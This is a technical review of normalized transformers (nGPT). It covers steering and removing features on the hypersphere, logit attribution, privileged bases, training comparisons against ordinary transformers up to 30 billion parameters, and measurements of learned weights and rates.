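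Anyone who can edit a hidden state can also measure its norm, so steering in an ordinary model can be just as precise if researchers scale the edit to that norm. They can also rotate the state by a fixed angle, and Aparin and Gaintseva found that settings for this method were much less sensitive to norm. Normalization removes the need for a correction that is easy to forget, but it does not make a new kind of steering possible.

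A researcher who edits the state also has to scale it back to length one, because an nGPT block does not normalize its input. A dose of 0.5 at $c = 0$ produces a vector of length 1.12. If the researcher leaves it at that length before an MLP block, the inputs to the neurons are 12% too large, and the old state counts for 12% more than it should in the next update.

On a sphere, strengthening one feature of a state weakens the others. Raising a score from 0 to $c'$ multiplies the scores on all perpendicular directions by $\sqrt{1 - c'^2}$, which is 0.89 when $c'$ is 0.447 and 0.71 when $c'$ is 0.7. The same reduction occurs in the input to each block of a pre-norm model, because that input is a copy of the state rescaled to a fixed length. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that this reduction helps explain why strong edits at a fixed norm damage fluency.

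### Removing a feature

If a state has length one and concept score $c$, suppression leaves a vector of length $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, who use this projection in a small hyperspherical network, note that it pushes the state off the sphere and into the interior. Scaling the state back to length one then multiplies everything else by

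$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - c^2}}$$

At $c = 0.6$, the remainder has length 0.8 and grows by a factor of 1.25. At $c = 0.9$ the factor is 2.3, and at $c = 1$ nothing remains to rescale. Most removals would have a much smaller effect. If 25 perpendicular features contribute equally to a state, each has a score of $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$, and removing one enlarges the others by 2%. Fraser and Wielopolski got less consistent results when they deleted weights than when they suppressed activations, and they attribute the difference to this redistribution.

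Overlapping features make this problem worse. In the earlier two-dimensional example, suppressing the reading direction for "cat" turned (1, 0) into (0.36, 0.48), which has length 0.6. Scaling it back to length one gives (0.6, 0.8), the vector that the model writes for "happy", so the edit has replaced "cat" with "happy". Two dimensions exaggerate the problem because removing one direction leaves only a line. In thousands of dimensions, the enlarged remainder would usually be spread over many features.

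Pre-norm models also rescale the remaining contributions when a component is removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) isolates this effect at the final LayerNorm by removing the output of one attention head and holding the outputs of all later components fixed, so that only the final normalization factor can change. That change alone recovered a significant part of the lost logit difference. Removing the head's output had shortened the hidden state, so the model divided by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grew.

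If an edit shortens a pre-norm state by a fifth, later blocks can turn it more easily, provided they still write vectors of the same size. In nGPT, the edited state is returned to length one, so a proposal at a given angle turns it exactly as far as it would have without the edit.

Networks can appear to compensate for a removal in ways other than rescaling. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied a task about factual verdicts in Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, and found later components that oppose a signal whenever it is present. In 68 of the 81 downstream directions they examined, the response changed linearly with the strength of the signal. On this account, removing the signal is one of many possible changes to its strength, and the opposing response disappears with it. Unit length doesn't prevent a network from learning such opposing components,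 so a removal in nGPT could also affect the output less than the size of the removed part suggests.

### How long an edit lasts

An edit at one layer has to survive the updates that follow. Suppose that a block's proposal is perpendicular both to the hidden state and to $s$, and that every coordinate has the same eigen learning rate $\alpha$. The update multiplies the part of the state along $s$ by $1 - \alpha$, and normalization then divides it by the length of the new vector. The concept score keeps this fraction of its value:

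$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2 + \alpha^2}}$$

In their 36-layer model, Loshchilov and colleagues measured an average $\alpha$ of 0.20 for the attention blocks and 0.32 for the MLPs. At these values, an attention block keeps 0.970 of the score and an MLP keeps 0.905, so a layer keeps about 0.88 and ten such layers keep about 0.27.

Even a state turned fully onto $s$, with everything else removed, would have a score of only 0.27 ten layers later. If steering a single early layer of an nGPT model had a strong and lasting effect, later blocks would almost certainly be helping by reading the feature and writing it, or its consequences, back into the state.

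An edit also fades in a pre-norm model, because new content dilutes it. In GPT2-XL, the norm of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer, so 0.64 of the score remains after ten layers if later blocks write nothing along $s$. The edit fades faster in nGPT on these numbers, but the two models differ in depth, training and much else.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If a block responds to the feature by writing more of it, the score may not fall at all. If the proposals lie 60 degrees from the state instead of 90 and still contain nothing along $s$, the sum is longer before normalization, so the edit shrinks more. One layer then keeps 0.67 of the score, and ten layers keep 0.02. Real proposals probably resemble the state somewhat, and part of that resemblance may be the edit itself. The formula is best used as a baseline for comparison with measurements.

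If a feature is removed by setting its score to zero, the score stays at zero under the same assumptions, however many updates follow. But a block that writes the feature can bring it back in one update. If an MLP proposal has a score of 0.5 on $s$ and $\alpha$ is 0.32, the state's score rises from 0 to 0.21. Lasting removal therefore requires repeating the suppression after every block that writes the feature, or changing the weights that write it.

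### Attributing an output to its sources

*Direct logit attribution* splits a logit into one term per component. It counts what each component wrote to the hidden state and ignores its influence on later components. In a pre-norm model the final hidden state is the embedding $e$ plus the outputs $b_k$ of all the blocks, so the logit of a token with output vector $w$ is

$$z = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(w \cdot e + \sum_k w \cdot b_k\right)$$

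Here $\sigma$ is the number the final RMSNorm divides by, and $w$ includes the learned factors. Only $\sigma$ depends on the whole state. Freezing it at its observed value gives terms that add up exactly to the logit.

In nGPT every update ends with a normalization. Call the length it divides by $N_k$, and assume one rate per block to keep the notation short. The contribution of block $k$, whose unit-length proposal is $p_k$, to the final hidden state is then

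$$\frac{\alpha_k}{N_k}\left(\prod_{j>k}\frac{1-\alpha_j}{N_j}\right)p_k$$

The terms still add up exactly only if the researcher freezes $N_k$, every later $N_j$, and the length by which the model divided the block's raw output. In a 24-layer model, the direct path from the first block to the output passes through 48 update normalizations and one normalization of the proposal, compared with only the final normalization in a pre-norm model.

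A single run of the model provides all of these numbers, so the only extra work is keeping track of them. The more serious problem is that freezing the factors gives a less accurate estimate of the effect of removing a component. In a pre-norm model, if the other blocks' outputs stay fixed, removing one component changes $\sigma$, which rescales all the remaining terms equally. The token ranking is therefore the same whether or not $\sigma$ is frozen. In nGPT, the removal also changes the relative weights of the remaining terms, so freezing the factors can change the ranking.

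In a layer with rates of 0.20 for attention and 0.32 for the MLP, where the initial state and the two proposals are all perpendicular, the result contains 0.878 of the initial state, 0.219 of the attention proposal and 0.426 of the MLP proposal. Deleting the attention term with everything else frozen leaves 0.878 of the initial state and 0.426 of the MLP proposal. Running the layer again without the attention update, but with the same MLP proposal, gives 0.905 and 0.426. The initial state is now larger relative to the MLP proposal, which could change which token ranks highest. The difference is small here, but a deep network repeats the process dozens of times.

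Ordinary models can avoid even the one frozen factor if fine-tuning is used to remove LayerNorm. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) extends this method to models as large as GPT-2 XL. Removing normalization from nGPT would remove the constraint that defines it. The approximate version by Franke and colleagues is a compromise that replaces the normalization after each update with multiplication by a constant. A block's direct path then contains the normalization of its own proposal, but the later updates on the path no longer depend on the rest of the state.

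### Whether the coordinate axes mean anything

If features lay along the coordinate axes, a researcher could find them by looking at single coordinates. Nothing in the design of a pre-norm model encourages this alignment, because *SliceGPT* (2024) proves that models with RMSNorm have a rotation symmetry. RMSNorm's learned factors do not break the symmetry, because the block's input weights can absorb them, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

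nGPT's eigen learning rates do break it, unless each block uses a single rate for all coordinates. If no two rates in a layer are equal, the only changes of axes that leave the form of the update intact are reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. Unit length is not what breaks the symmetry, because rotating a vector leaves its length alone.

When coordinates have unequal update rates, an edit that steers or removes a feature can change direction in later updates. For example, if an edit is spread equally over two coordinates with rates of 0.1 and 0.3, and no block writes to either, the first keeps $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ of its value after ten updates and the second keeps $0.7^{10} \approx 0.03$. These figures ignore normalization, which scales both coordinates alike. The edit starts 45 degrees from the first axis and ends less than 5 degrees from it, so a researcher who looked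 for it along its original direction would miss part of it.

A removed feature could also return without any block writing it. Let $s$ be $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ in those two coordinates, and let the state be $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, whose score is zero. Multiplying the coordinates by 0.9 and 0.7 gives $(0.9, -0.7)/\sqrt{2}$, whose dot product with $s$ is 0.1. Directions along an axis have neither problem, so training might favour axes for features that many layers need, and place the longest-lived ones on coordinates with low rates. This is a conjecture, and its importance depends on how widely the rates vary between coordinates, which we can't tell from per-layer averages.

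In ordinary models, too, some axes behave differently from the rest, although nothing in the architecture singles them out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates per hidden state. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates took extreme values. They measured the effect with *kurtosis*, a statistic that equals 3 for values from a bell curve and rises when extreme values are common. A vector built from features in random directions should have a kurtosis of about 3. The hidden states had a far higher kurtosis, which dropped to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so the extreme values were tied to the original axes.

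Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause of the extreme values. Replacing LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that treats all coordinates alike did not remove them. They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the hidden state and the blocks. It learned just as well, but the extreme values now appeared along the axes that the blocks used rather than those of the hidden state. By elimination, they suspected Adam, which scales the training step separately for each coordinate. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reproduces the effect in a model with 12 million parameters and reports that the preferred axes disappear when plain stochastic gradient descent replaces Adam.

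Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, explains why. Adam squares each coordinate of the gradient, and rotating before squaring gives a different result from rotating after. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs does not affect Adam. Singh trained copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation of the queries and keys within each attention head. Under Adam, the copies diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%.

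Adam is therefore unaffected by the same changes of axes that nGPT's update allows when its rates are all different. Both single out the same axes, so finding axis-aligned features in a trained nGPT model would not show that the eigen learning rates caused them. Loshchilov and Ginsburg train with a modified Adam that still works coordinate by coordinate, so both the optimizer and the rates influence their newer models. A fair test would compare models with one rate per block to models with one rate per coordinate, all trained with the same optimizer. Using one rate per block would sacrifice little capability, since in the half-billion-parameter ablation it slightly raised the loss but also slightly raised average accuracy on other tasks.

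Breaking the symmetry might be useful in itself. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) does so deliberately inside attention heads, by adding random biases to queries and values and changing those biases with each batch of training data. One preferred direction would leave the other dimensions free to rotate, so a space of $d$ dimensions needs at least $d$ independent preferred directions. But a preferred axis need not correspond to a concept a person would recognize. Elhage and colleagues found that models trained equally well without preferred axes, and regarded the axes as a side effect of training.

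### The case for easier interpretation

The optimistic argument starts with Loshchilov and colleagues' claim that, in an ordinary transformer, embeddings of different lengths can make a dot product an inaccurate measure of similarity. With unit vectors, the dot product is always a cosine between −1 and 1, on the same scale at every layer. Loshchilov and Ginsburg call nGPT's vectors anchors, and the dot products measure similarity to them. Fraser and Wielopolski see the sphere as a natural setting for edits along a direction because cosine similarity there measures how concepts relate. They cite nGPT as a sign that the constraint helps interpretability as well as training.

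Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, point out that a hyperplane can separate a tight cluster on a sphere from everything else on it. In ordinary flat space this can fail, because other points may surround the cluster. Loshchilov and colleagues repeat the point in support of nGPT. If concepts form such clusters, a linear probe should find them easily.

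The cosine between the hidden state and a neuron's reading vector is more useful in nGPT than in an ordinary model, because in nGPT it equals the neuron's input up to a known multiplier. Anyone can compute this cosine in an ordinary model by dividing the dot product by the norms, but the neuron's input there also depends on the length of its reading vector and on the factors in RMSNorm.

A concept score is bounded, but it measures a feature's share of the state, not its amount. For perpendicular feature directions, the squares of a unit vector's concept scores add up to at most one. Four equally strong features can therefore score 0.5 each, but 25 can score only 0.2 each. If a feature's score falls from 0.5 to 0.2 between two layers, the model may have weakened that feature or may only have added 21 others of equal strength. In a pre-norm model, a researcher can tell the two cases apart because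 the raw dot product $h \cdot s$ does not change when a block adds something perpendicular to $s$. Comparing scores across layers also assumes that the feature keeps the same direction, which unequal eigen learning rates make less likely.

The separation argument holds only if related hidden states cluster together, and placing them on a sphere does not ensure that they do. Wang and Isola studied contrastive learning, whose training loss directly rewards such clusters. In one experiment, they mapped photographs onto a circle using three versions of the same network, one untrained, one trained to classify and one trained contrastively. All three placed their outputs on the circle, but the contrastive version spread them most evenly and kept related images close together. nGPT is trained to predict the next token, an objective that does not explicitly reward spreading hidden states out.

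Loshchilov and colleagues found that nGPT's token embeddings form clusters instead of covering the sphere evenly, possibly because of patterns in language. Whether this clustering helps depends on the gaps between clusters. Fraser and Wielopolski warn that, unless training prevents it, representations bunch up in small regions of the sphere, where they are hard to separate and to intervene on. They added a term to their training loss to push the representations apart.

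Pre-norm models already have much of this advantage. RMSNorm puts the copy of the hidden state that each block receives on a sphere, or on a stretched sphere if its learned scale factors differ. Stretching maps hyperplanes to hyperplanes, so any cluster that a hyperplane can separate on the sphere remains separable afterwards. A researcher who trains a probe on normalized hidden states gets the same geometry without changing the architecture. The argument favours nGPT only if its training also produces tighter or better-spaced clusters.

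Normalizing the state to length one does not solve the problem of superposition. Fixing the length of a vector with 4,096 entries removes only one degree of freedom, so a model that represents more features than it has dimensions still has to let them overlap. Normalization also doesn't make the overlaps less harmful, because it divides a feature's signal and the interference from other features by the same number.

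## Training comparisons: what normalization does to capability

The main training comparisons, from 2024, 2025 and 2026, found that normalized models predict text better than ordinary transformers, even though fixing every vector's length takes away something an ordinary transformer can use. The size of the advantage is much less certain because it depends heavily on which ordinary model serves as the baseline.

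These comparisons measure *loss*, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Validation loss is the same quantity measured on text kept out of training. A loss of 2.252 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-2.252}$, about 0.105. Researchers often convert a difference in loss into a speed-up. If one model needs 100 billion tokens to reach a loss that another reaches after 50 billion, the second model's speed-up is 2.

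Small differences in loss correspond to large speed-ups because loss falls slowly as training computation increases. Loshchilov and Ginsburg use a reference curve on which loss is proportional to $C^{-0.054}$, where $C$ is the total computation spent on training. Doubling $C$ lowers the loss by 3.7%, and lowering the loss by 1% takes about 20% more computation. By this rough conversion, reducing the baseline's loss by 3.7% would eliminate a twofold speed-up.

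### The 2024 results

Loshchilov and colleagues trained models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and tuned the learning rate separately for the normalized transformer (nGPT) and the ordinary one. nGPT reached the same validation loss with about 4 times fewer training tokens at a context length (the stretch of text a model sees at once) of 1,000 tokens, 10 times fewer at 4,000 and 20 times fewer at 8,000. With a context of 4,000 tokens, the larger nGPT model took 20,000 training steps to reach a loss that the ordinary model reached after 200,000.

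Each nGPT training step took 80% longer than the ordinary model's at a context length of 4,000 tokens and 60% longer at 8,000. This was partly because the code merged the ordinary model's normalizations with neighbouring operations but did not yet do so for nGPT. The speed-ups in training time were therefore about 5.6 times and 12.5 times, respectively.

Accuracy on standard language tests followed a similar pattern. The longest nGPT runs levelled off, however, so learning ten times faster does not necessarily make the final model much better. Loshchilov and colleagues took the plateau as a sign that models of this size were close to their capacity.

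The nGPT ablations suggest that the design tolerates simplification but is sensitive to its settings. Replacing each vector of scaling factors and eigen learning rates with a single learned number raised the loss by 0.62%. Changing only the logit factor $s_z$, so that it learned 32 times more slowly, raised the loss by 3.12%. A mistake in one setting can therefore erase an advantage as large as the one nGPT showed in later comparisons.

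Another test used books, with texts of up to 32,000 tokens. The ordinary model's predictions became much worse beyond the length it had trained on, while nGPT's stayed about as good. Query-key normalization explains part of this difference, but nGPT kept a substantial lead without it. The ordinary model did not have query-key normalization, so it is unclear how much of the gap adding it would have closed.

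### Why the speed-up shrank

In the notes to their public code, Loshchilov and colleagues pointed out a problem with their original experiments. They had stored the weight matrices of both models in *bfloat16*, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.04, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00024 apart, so adding a training step of 0.0001 to a weight of that size leaves it unchanged. In the public code, moving from 32-bit storage to bfloat16 had only a moderate effect on nGPT but made the ordinary model much worse. They suggest that nGPT may be less sensitive to rounding, though they do not rule out a fault in the public code, which produced even larger speed-ups than their internal version.

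In 2025, an open-source reproduction sponsored by Nous Research kept the weights in 32 bits. Its nGPT models, with half a billion parameters, closely matched the published results, but its ordinary models were better than the published ones. nGPT's speed-up over ordinary models fell from 4 times to between 1.5 and 2 times with a context of 1,000 tokens, and from 10 times to about 4 times with a context of 4,000. The reproduction's figures are read off graphs by eye and come from runs of about 200 billion tokens, compared with about 400 billion in the original. Since the speed-up grows with the length of the run, storage precision may not account for the whole drop.

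The other large correction came from query-key normalization, a small change to attention that gives an ordinary model most of nGPT's gain. Franke and colleagues trained half-billion-parameter models on budgets of 5 to 70 billion tokens. nGPT's average speed-up was 1.8 over an ordinary model without query-key normalization, but only 1.29 over one with it. For anGPT, their approximate version of nGPT, the figures were 2.0 and 1.4. In a smaller ablation on 10 billion tokens, adding query-key normalization to the ordinary model improved its loss by 2.1%, while the complete nGPT design improved it by 3.0%.

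This seems to conflict with Loshchilov and colleagues' finding that removing query-key normalization from nGPT raises the loss by only 0.12%. They concluded that query-key normalization does not explain nGPT's better performance. Both results make sense if it solves largely the same problem as nGPT's other normalization. nGPT's unit-length hidden state and weights already limit the size of queries and keys, so normalizing them again adds little. An ordinary model gains much more because nothing else limits them.

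The data also differed. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens, so a 400-billion-token run repeats it more than 40 times. An ordinary model learns less and less from repeated text, so its loss curve flattens and it needs many more tokens to close even a modest gap in loss. Franke and colleagues used a collection of 627 billion tokens and never completed a full pass. Their runs were also shorter than the longest of 2024 and used a context of 2,000 tokens, so they did not test the conditions in which nGPT had looked best. A faulty copy of nGPT is unlikely to explain the smaller speed-up, because their code reproduced the official losses of both nGPT and the ordinary model in a short test.

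| Comparison | Ordinary baseline | Token speed-up | Extra time per step | Speed-up in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nGPT, 2024, context 4,000 | no query-key normalization, 16-bit weights | 10 | 80% | 5.6 |
| nGPT, 2024, context 8,000 | the same | 20 | 60% | 12.5 |
| nGPT, 2025 reproduction, context 4,000 | 32-bit weights | about 4 | | |
| nGPT, Franke and colleagues | with query-key normalization | 1.29 | 9.6% | 1.18 |
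| anGPT, Franke and colleagues | with query-key normalization | 1.4 | 2.75% | 1.36 |
| nGPT, 2026, 30 billion parameters | hybrid model, standard optimizer | about 2 | about 6% | 1.9 |

Franke and colleagues also tested whether the advantage grows with scale. They trained anGPT and the stronger ordinary model at sizes from 32 million to 1 billion parameters and fitted a power law to the lowest loss at each level of computation. anGPT's losses were lower throughout, but the exponents were nearly identical and did not differ significantly ($p = 0.073$). On this evidence, normalization gives an advantage of a roughly constant factor. The fits provide little evidence about models much larger than a billion parameters. Franke and colleagues also did not repeat runs with different random seeds, so differences this small may partly reflect chance.

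They also tried a simpler way to limit the growth of hidden-state norms with depth, dividing the output of each layer's normalization by the square root of the layer number. This did no better than the stronger ordinary model, so limiting that growth is probably not enough to produce the gain, at least in a 24-layer model trained on 10 billion tokens.

### Up to 30 billion parameters

In August 2026, Loshchilov and Ginsburg reported the largest comparison, which used six sizes of the hybrid mixture-of-experts architecture. The percentages show how much lower nGPT's loss was.

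| Total parameters | Training tokens (billions) | Validation loss, ordinary | Validation loss, nGPT | Lower by | Training loss lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 88 | 1.6435 | 1.5881 | 3.37% | 2.99% |
| 2 billion | 140 | 1.5230 | 1.4829 | 2.63% | 2.13% |
| 4 billion | 215 | 1.4330 | 1.3928 | 2.81% | 2.34% |
| 7 billion | 310 | 1.3680 | 1.3310 | 2.70% | 2.33% |
| 14 billion | 560 | 1.2827 | 1.2489 | 2.63% | 2.69% |
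| 30 billion | 1,000 | 1.2113 | 1.1754 | 2.97% | 3.78% |

At 30 billion parameters, the loss gap of 0.0359 means that nGPT gives the correct next token a probability about 3.7% higher, in relative terms, than the ordinary model does on average. nGPT reached the ordinary model's final loss with about half as many tokens. It learned more slowly at first and overtook the ordinary model later, so a short trial could miss the benefit.

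These results are good evidence that a fairly large modern model can learn well with unit-length vectors, but weaker evidence that unit length causes the improvement, because Loshchilov and Ginsburg changed the training method at the same time. They trained the ordinary models with standard Adam and a learning rate that stays constant for most of training before it falls. For the nGPT models, they used a modified Adam with different momentum settings, a learning rate that falls quickly at first and then slowly, and a cap on how far each weight vector can rotate. They had a limited compute budget and say they did not attempt exhaustive ablations.

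They did measure one part of the optimizer separately. Adam divides the running average of each weight's gradient by $\sqrt{v} + \epsilon$, where $\sqrt{v}$ is the gradient's typical size and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, here $10^{-8}$. When gradients are much smaller than $\epsilon$, the weight barely moves. At the end of training, the median $\sqrt{v}$ in the 30-billion-parameter nGPT model was $10^{-9}$, at which standard Adam would take only 9% of a full step. The modified optimizer's adjustable gate raises this to about 24%.

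In nGPT models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the gentler gate saved 15–20% of the tokens needed to reach a given loss. If it saved the same share at 30 billion parameters, nGPT without the gentler gate would need about 59–63% of the ordinary model's tokens instead of 50%, a speed-up of 1.6–1.7 times instead of 2. The saving could be larger at that size because the median gradient shrinks as the models grow. The ordinary models might also benefit from the gate, or from a smaller $\epsilon$, if their gradients are similarly small.

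Two other additions to the optimizer mattered little. Adding random noise to rarely updated weights improved the loss by at most 0.1%, and removing the part of each gradient that would only change a vector's length had a similarly modest effect. Loshchilov and Ginsburg conclude that most of the improvement comes from the normalized design together with the complete training recipe, but how much each contributes remains open. Training the ordinary model with the same gate, momentum settings and learning-rate schedule would do much to answer this, since none of the three requires unit-length vectors.

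The results weigh against the idea that nGPT's advantage comes entirely from stabilizing attention. Only six of the 52 layers in the 30-billion-parameter model are attention layers, yet the speed-up is larger than Franke and colleagues found in models with attention in every layer. Either normalization also helps the non-attention layers, or the new recipe accounts for much of the gain.

These models trained with a context of 8,192 tokens, close to the length at which nGPT had shown a twentyfold speed-up in 2024, but their speed-up was about twofold. Although the architecture, data and baseline had all changed, the earlier figure clearly does not hold for long contexts in general.

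It is also unclear whether nGPT's advantage grows with model size. Between 2 and 14 billion parameters, the gap in validation loss stays between 2.6% and 2.8%, which fits the constant factor that Franke and colleagues found for anGPT. The gap widens at 30 billion, especially in training loss. But the data contained only about 500 billion unique tokens, so the largest models were trained on most of them at least twice. If nGPT were better at learning repeated text, we would expect its lead to be larger in training loss than in validation loss, though the comparison is loose because the two losses come from different kinds of data.

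Loshchilov and Ginsburg also changed the activation function in their nGPT models' MLPs from squared ReLU to SwiGLU, the gated function used in the original nGPT. This lowered validation loss by a further 0.4–0.9% but slowed training by up to 5%. The gain from normalization and its recipe is about three to nine times as large as the gain from this routine design choice.

### What the average loss can hide

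A lower average loss doesn't guarantee that a model is better at everything. The studies by Franke and colleagues and by Loshchilov and Ginsburg report only losses. The 2024 models and the 2025 reproduction were also compared on standard tests, such as completing sentences and answering science questions, but a difference of one percentage point on these tests is probably noise. In the 2024 ablations, fixing the MLP scaling factors raised average accuracy from 54.4% to 55.5%, the highest of any variant, even though it raised the loss by 0.05%.

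*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes small transformers trained on tasks with known solutions, with the hidden state forced onto a sphere but without the rest of nGPT's design. The constrained models learned modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) faster, but failed on a task about combining rearrangements of five objects. The failure may not carry over to nGPT language models, which have far more dimensions and use scaling factors to compensate for lost magnitudes. The result is still a reason to test specific abilities, because it shows that the same constraint can help with one kind of computation and obstruct another, and an average over web text could easily hide this difference.

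The large comparisons also stop at pretraining, the initial phase of learning to predict text. They don't show whether a normalized model responds as well to *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns it into an assistant or adapts it to a task. Ordinary fine-tuning code would let the weight vectors drift away from length one, so it would need to be changed to rescale them after each step. Methods that leave the original weights alone and train a small added matrix have the same problem, because the vectors in the combined matrix no longer have length one.

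### Runtime, tuning and tools

Most of the extra time per step came from the implementation. It fell from 80% in the first nGPT experiments to 9.6% in the tests by Franke and colleagues, who used a compiler that merges operations, and to about 6% in the 30-billion-parameter model. Franke and colleagues also found that, after training, nGPT ran about 3% slower than the ordinary model, while anGPT ran at about the same speed. These slowdowns are small given how many tokens normalization seems to save.

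Tuning also adds to the cost of training. nGPT doesn't use weight decay, so it has fewer settings to tune, and the most important one left is the learning rate. Developers normally find a good learning rate on small models and use it for a large one, because trying several at full size is too expensive.

Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026) found in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* that the best learning rate for the original nGPT changed with the model's width (the number of entries in the hidden state) and the number of training tokens, though not much with the number of layers. A rate tuned on a small, short run therefore can't simply be reused for a wider model or a longer run. In their corrected version, νGPT, the learning rate for the blocks' matrices is proportional to the width to the power −3/4 and to the number of tokens to the power −1/3. The original version reached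 about the same loss when its learning rates were well chosen, so the correction saves tuning effort without improving the model much. Ordinary transformers need nearly the same adjustment for tokens, so it is not specific to normalization.

The settings that Loshchilov and Ginsburg chose provide an independent check on the rule by Shigida and colleagues. Between their 7-billion and 30-billion-parameter models, the width rises from 1,280 to 2,048 and the number of tokens from 310 billion to 1,000 billion. The rule would multiply the learning rate by 0.48. Loshchilov and Ginsburg, who say they have not worked out scaling rules, multiplied it by 0.43. A developer who uses the rule can probably avoid much of the trial and error in setting the learning rate.

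Software written for ordinary transformers causes other difficulties. *nGPT on the Hypersphere* (DbBested, 2026) describes one person's attempt to make nGPT competitive in a contest for language models that fit into 16 megabytes and train in about ten minutes. Someone else had already tried nGPT there and dismissed it. DbBested traced that failure to three mistakes in the initial set-up. One was starting some matrices at zero, a common practice that doesn't suit nGPT because a vector of zeros has no direction and cannot be scaled to length one. Correcting all three mistakes reduced the error from 1.69 to 1.27 bits per byte of text, and further work lowered it to 1.15.

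A compiler caused another problem by merging nGPT's normalizations with other operations and running them in bfloat16, which let rounding errors build up over 86 consecutive normalizations. DbBested fixed this by keeping the normalizations out of the merging. The logit factors $s_z$ also made results worse in runs of only 5,000 steps, apparently because the optimizer had too little time to learn them. These are small experiments by one person, but they suggest that a failed attempt to train nGPT may reflect a bug rather than a flaw in the architecture.

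The unit-length constraint makes a trained model easier to compress. Developers often compress models by storing the weights with fewer bits, and the rounding changes both the length and the direction of each weight vector. In nGPT the correct length is always one, so the software can restore it when it unpacks the weights. In DbBested's tests, restoring the length reduced the error added by compression from 0.35 to 0.008 bits per byte.

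Researchers can study a normalized model without training one. The reproduction sponsored by Nous Research links to a half-billion-parameter nGPT model trained on 200 billion tokens with a context of 4,000 tokens.

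## Measurements inside trained models, with and without normalization

Low loss means that a normalized model predicts text well, but it is little evidence that the model's vectors are easy to interpret. Published measurements of trained nGPT models cover their weights and learned multipliers, but don't test whether features are easier to find or edit. Researchers have tested interpretability tools more directly in the opposite case, on GPT-2 models fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm.

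### Embeddings and weight matrices in nGPT

Loshchilov and colleagues examined their nGPT models after 100,000 training steps, alongside ordinary models of the same sizes. They cite the dot products between pairs of nGPT's token embeddings as evidence that the embeddings cluster. Nearly all of these dot products would be close to 0 if the embeddings were spread evenly, but fewer were.

Dot products alone are weak evidence of clusters. If every embedding had a component of 0.3 along one shared direction and were otherwise random, a typical pair would have a cosine of 0.09, well above chance in 1,024 dimensions, without any clusters. Loshchilov and colleagues don't identify the tokens in each cluster, so the grouping could reflect meaning, spelling or frequency. The embeddings are also only the starting points. Hidden states in the middle layers, where researchers usually look for features,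 may be arranged quite differently.

The weight matrices differed more clearly. Multiplying by a matrix turns a sphere into an ellipsoid, and the matrix's *condition number* is the length of the ellipsoid's longest axis divided by that of its shortest. If those lengths are 3 and 0.03, the condition number is 100. The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, so a matrix that almost flattens some directions behaves as if its rank were lower.

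The attention matrices of the ordinary models had much higher condition numbers than nGPT's. Unequal vector lengths alone can cause this, so Loshchilov and colleagues rescaled the ordinary models' vectors to length one after training and measured again. The condition numbers fell but stayed above nGPT's, so the vectors in the ordinary matrices must also have overlapped more in direction.

This matters when interpreting weights one vector at a time. An attention head compares the hidden state with its query vectors. If it has 64 of them but the matrix has a rank of about 20, the vectors are mixtures of about 20 directions, and interpreting each one separately would be misleading. nGPT's vectors duplicate each other less. But a head that uses 20 directions may be simpler to describe than one that uses 64, so a low condition number is better evidence that a model uses its capacity than that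 its weights are easy to interpret.

Weight decay, as well as unit length, may contribute to the difference between nGPT and ordinary models. Loshchilov and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Kobayashi and colleagues that weight decay pushes attention layers towards low rank. Their ordinary models used weight decay and nGPT did not, so an ordinary model without weight decay would be a useful control.

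Such statistics are also hard to interpret in ordinary models. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting findings about effective rank, a measure of how many directions a matrix substantially uses, and about vectors that crowd into a few directions. Some researchers link low rank and crowding to poor performance in small models, while others find that crowding does no harm in clustering tasks. These statistics are weak evidence about interpretability if researchers disagree even about what they imply for performance.

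### Learned rates and scaling factors

The average eigen learning rates were 0.25 for attention and 0.37 for MLP blocks in the 24-layer nGPT model, and 0.20 and 0.32 in the 36-layer model. The deeper model takes smaller steps, but the overall effect is almost the same. If every proposal were perpendicular to the hidden state and each block had a single rate, later updates would replace almost all of the original embedding, leaving 0.8% of its weight at the end of the 24-layer model and 0.9% at the end of the 36-layer model.

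Loshchilov and colleagues suggest that MLP blocks have higher rates because they have more parameters and make better predictions. That could be right, but comparing how much two blocks change the state requires the angle between the state and each block's proposal as well as the rate. A rate of 0.20 towards a perpendicular proposal turns the state by 14 degrees, while a rate of 0.32 towards a proposal 30 degrees away turns it by 9.5 degrees.

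The averages also hide differences in the rates between coordinates. In the half-billion-parameter ablations, replacing the separate rates for each coordinate with a single rate per block raised the average attention rate from 0.22 to 0.30. This is weak evidence that the per-coordinate rates vary considerably. If they do, an edit to the hidden state would gradually drift away from its original direction.

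The scaling factors restore a good deal of magnitude. In the same ablations, the query-key factor averaged about 1.5. Because it multiplies both the query and the key, a factor of 1.5 raises the largest possible attention score from 8 to about 18, enough for a head to put nearly all its weight on one token.

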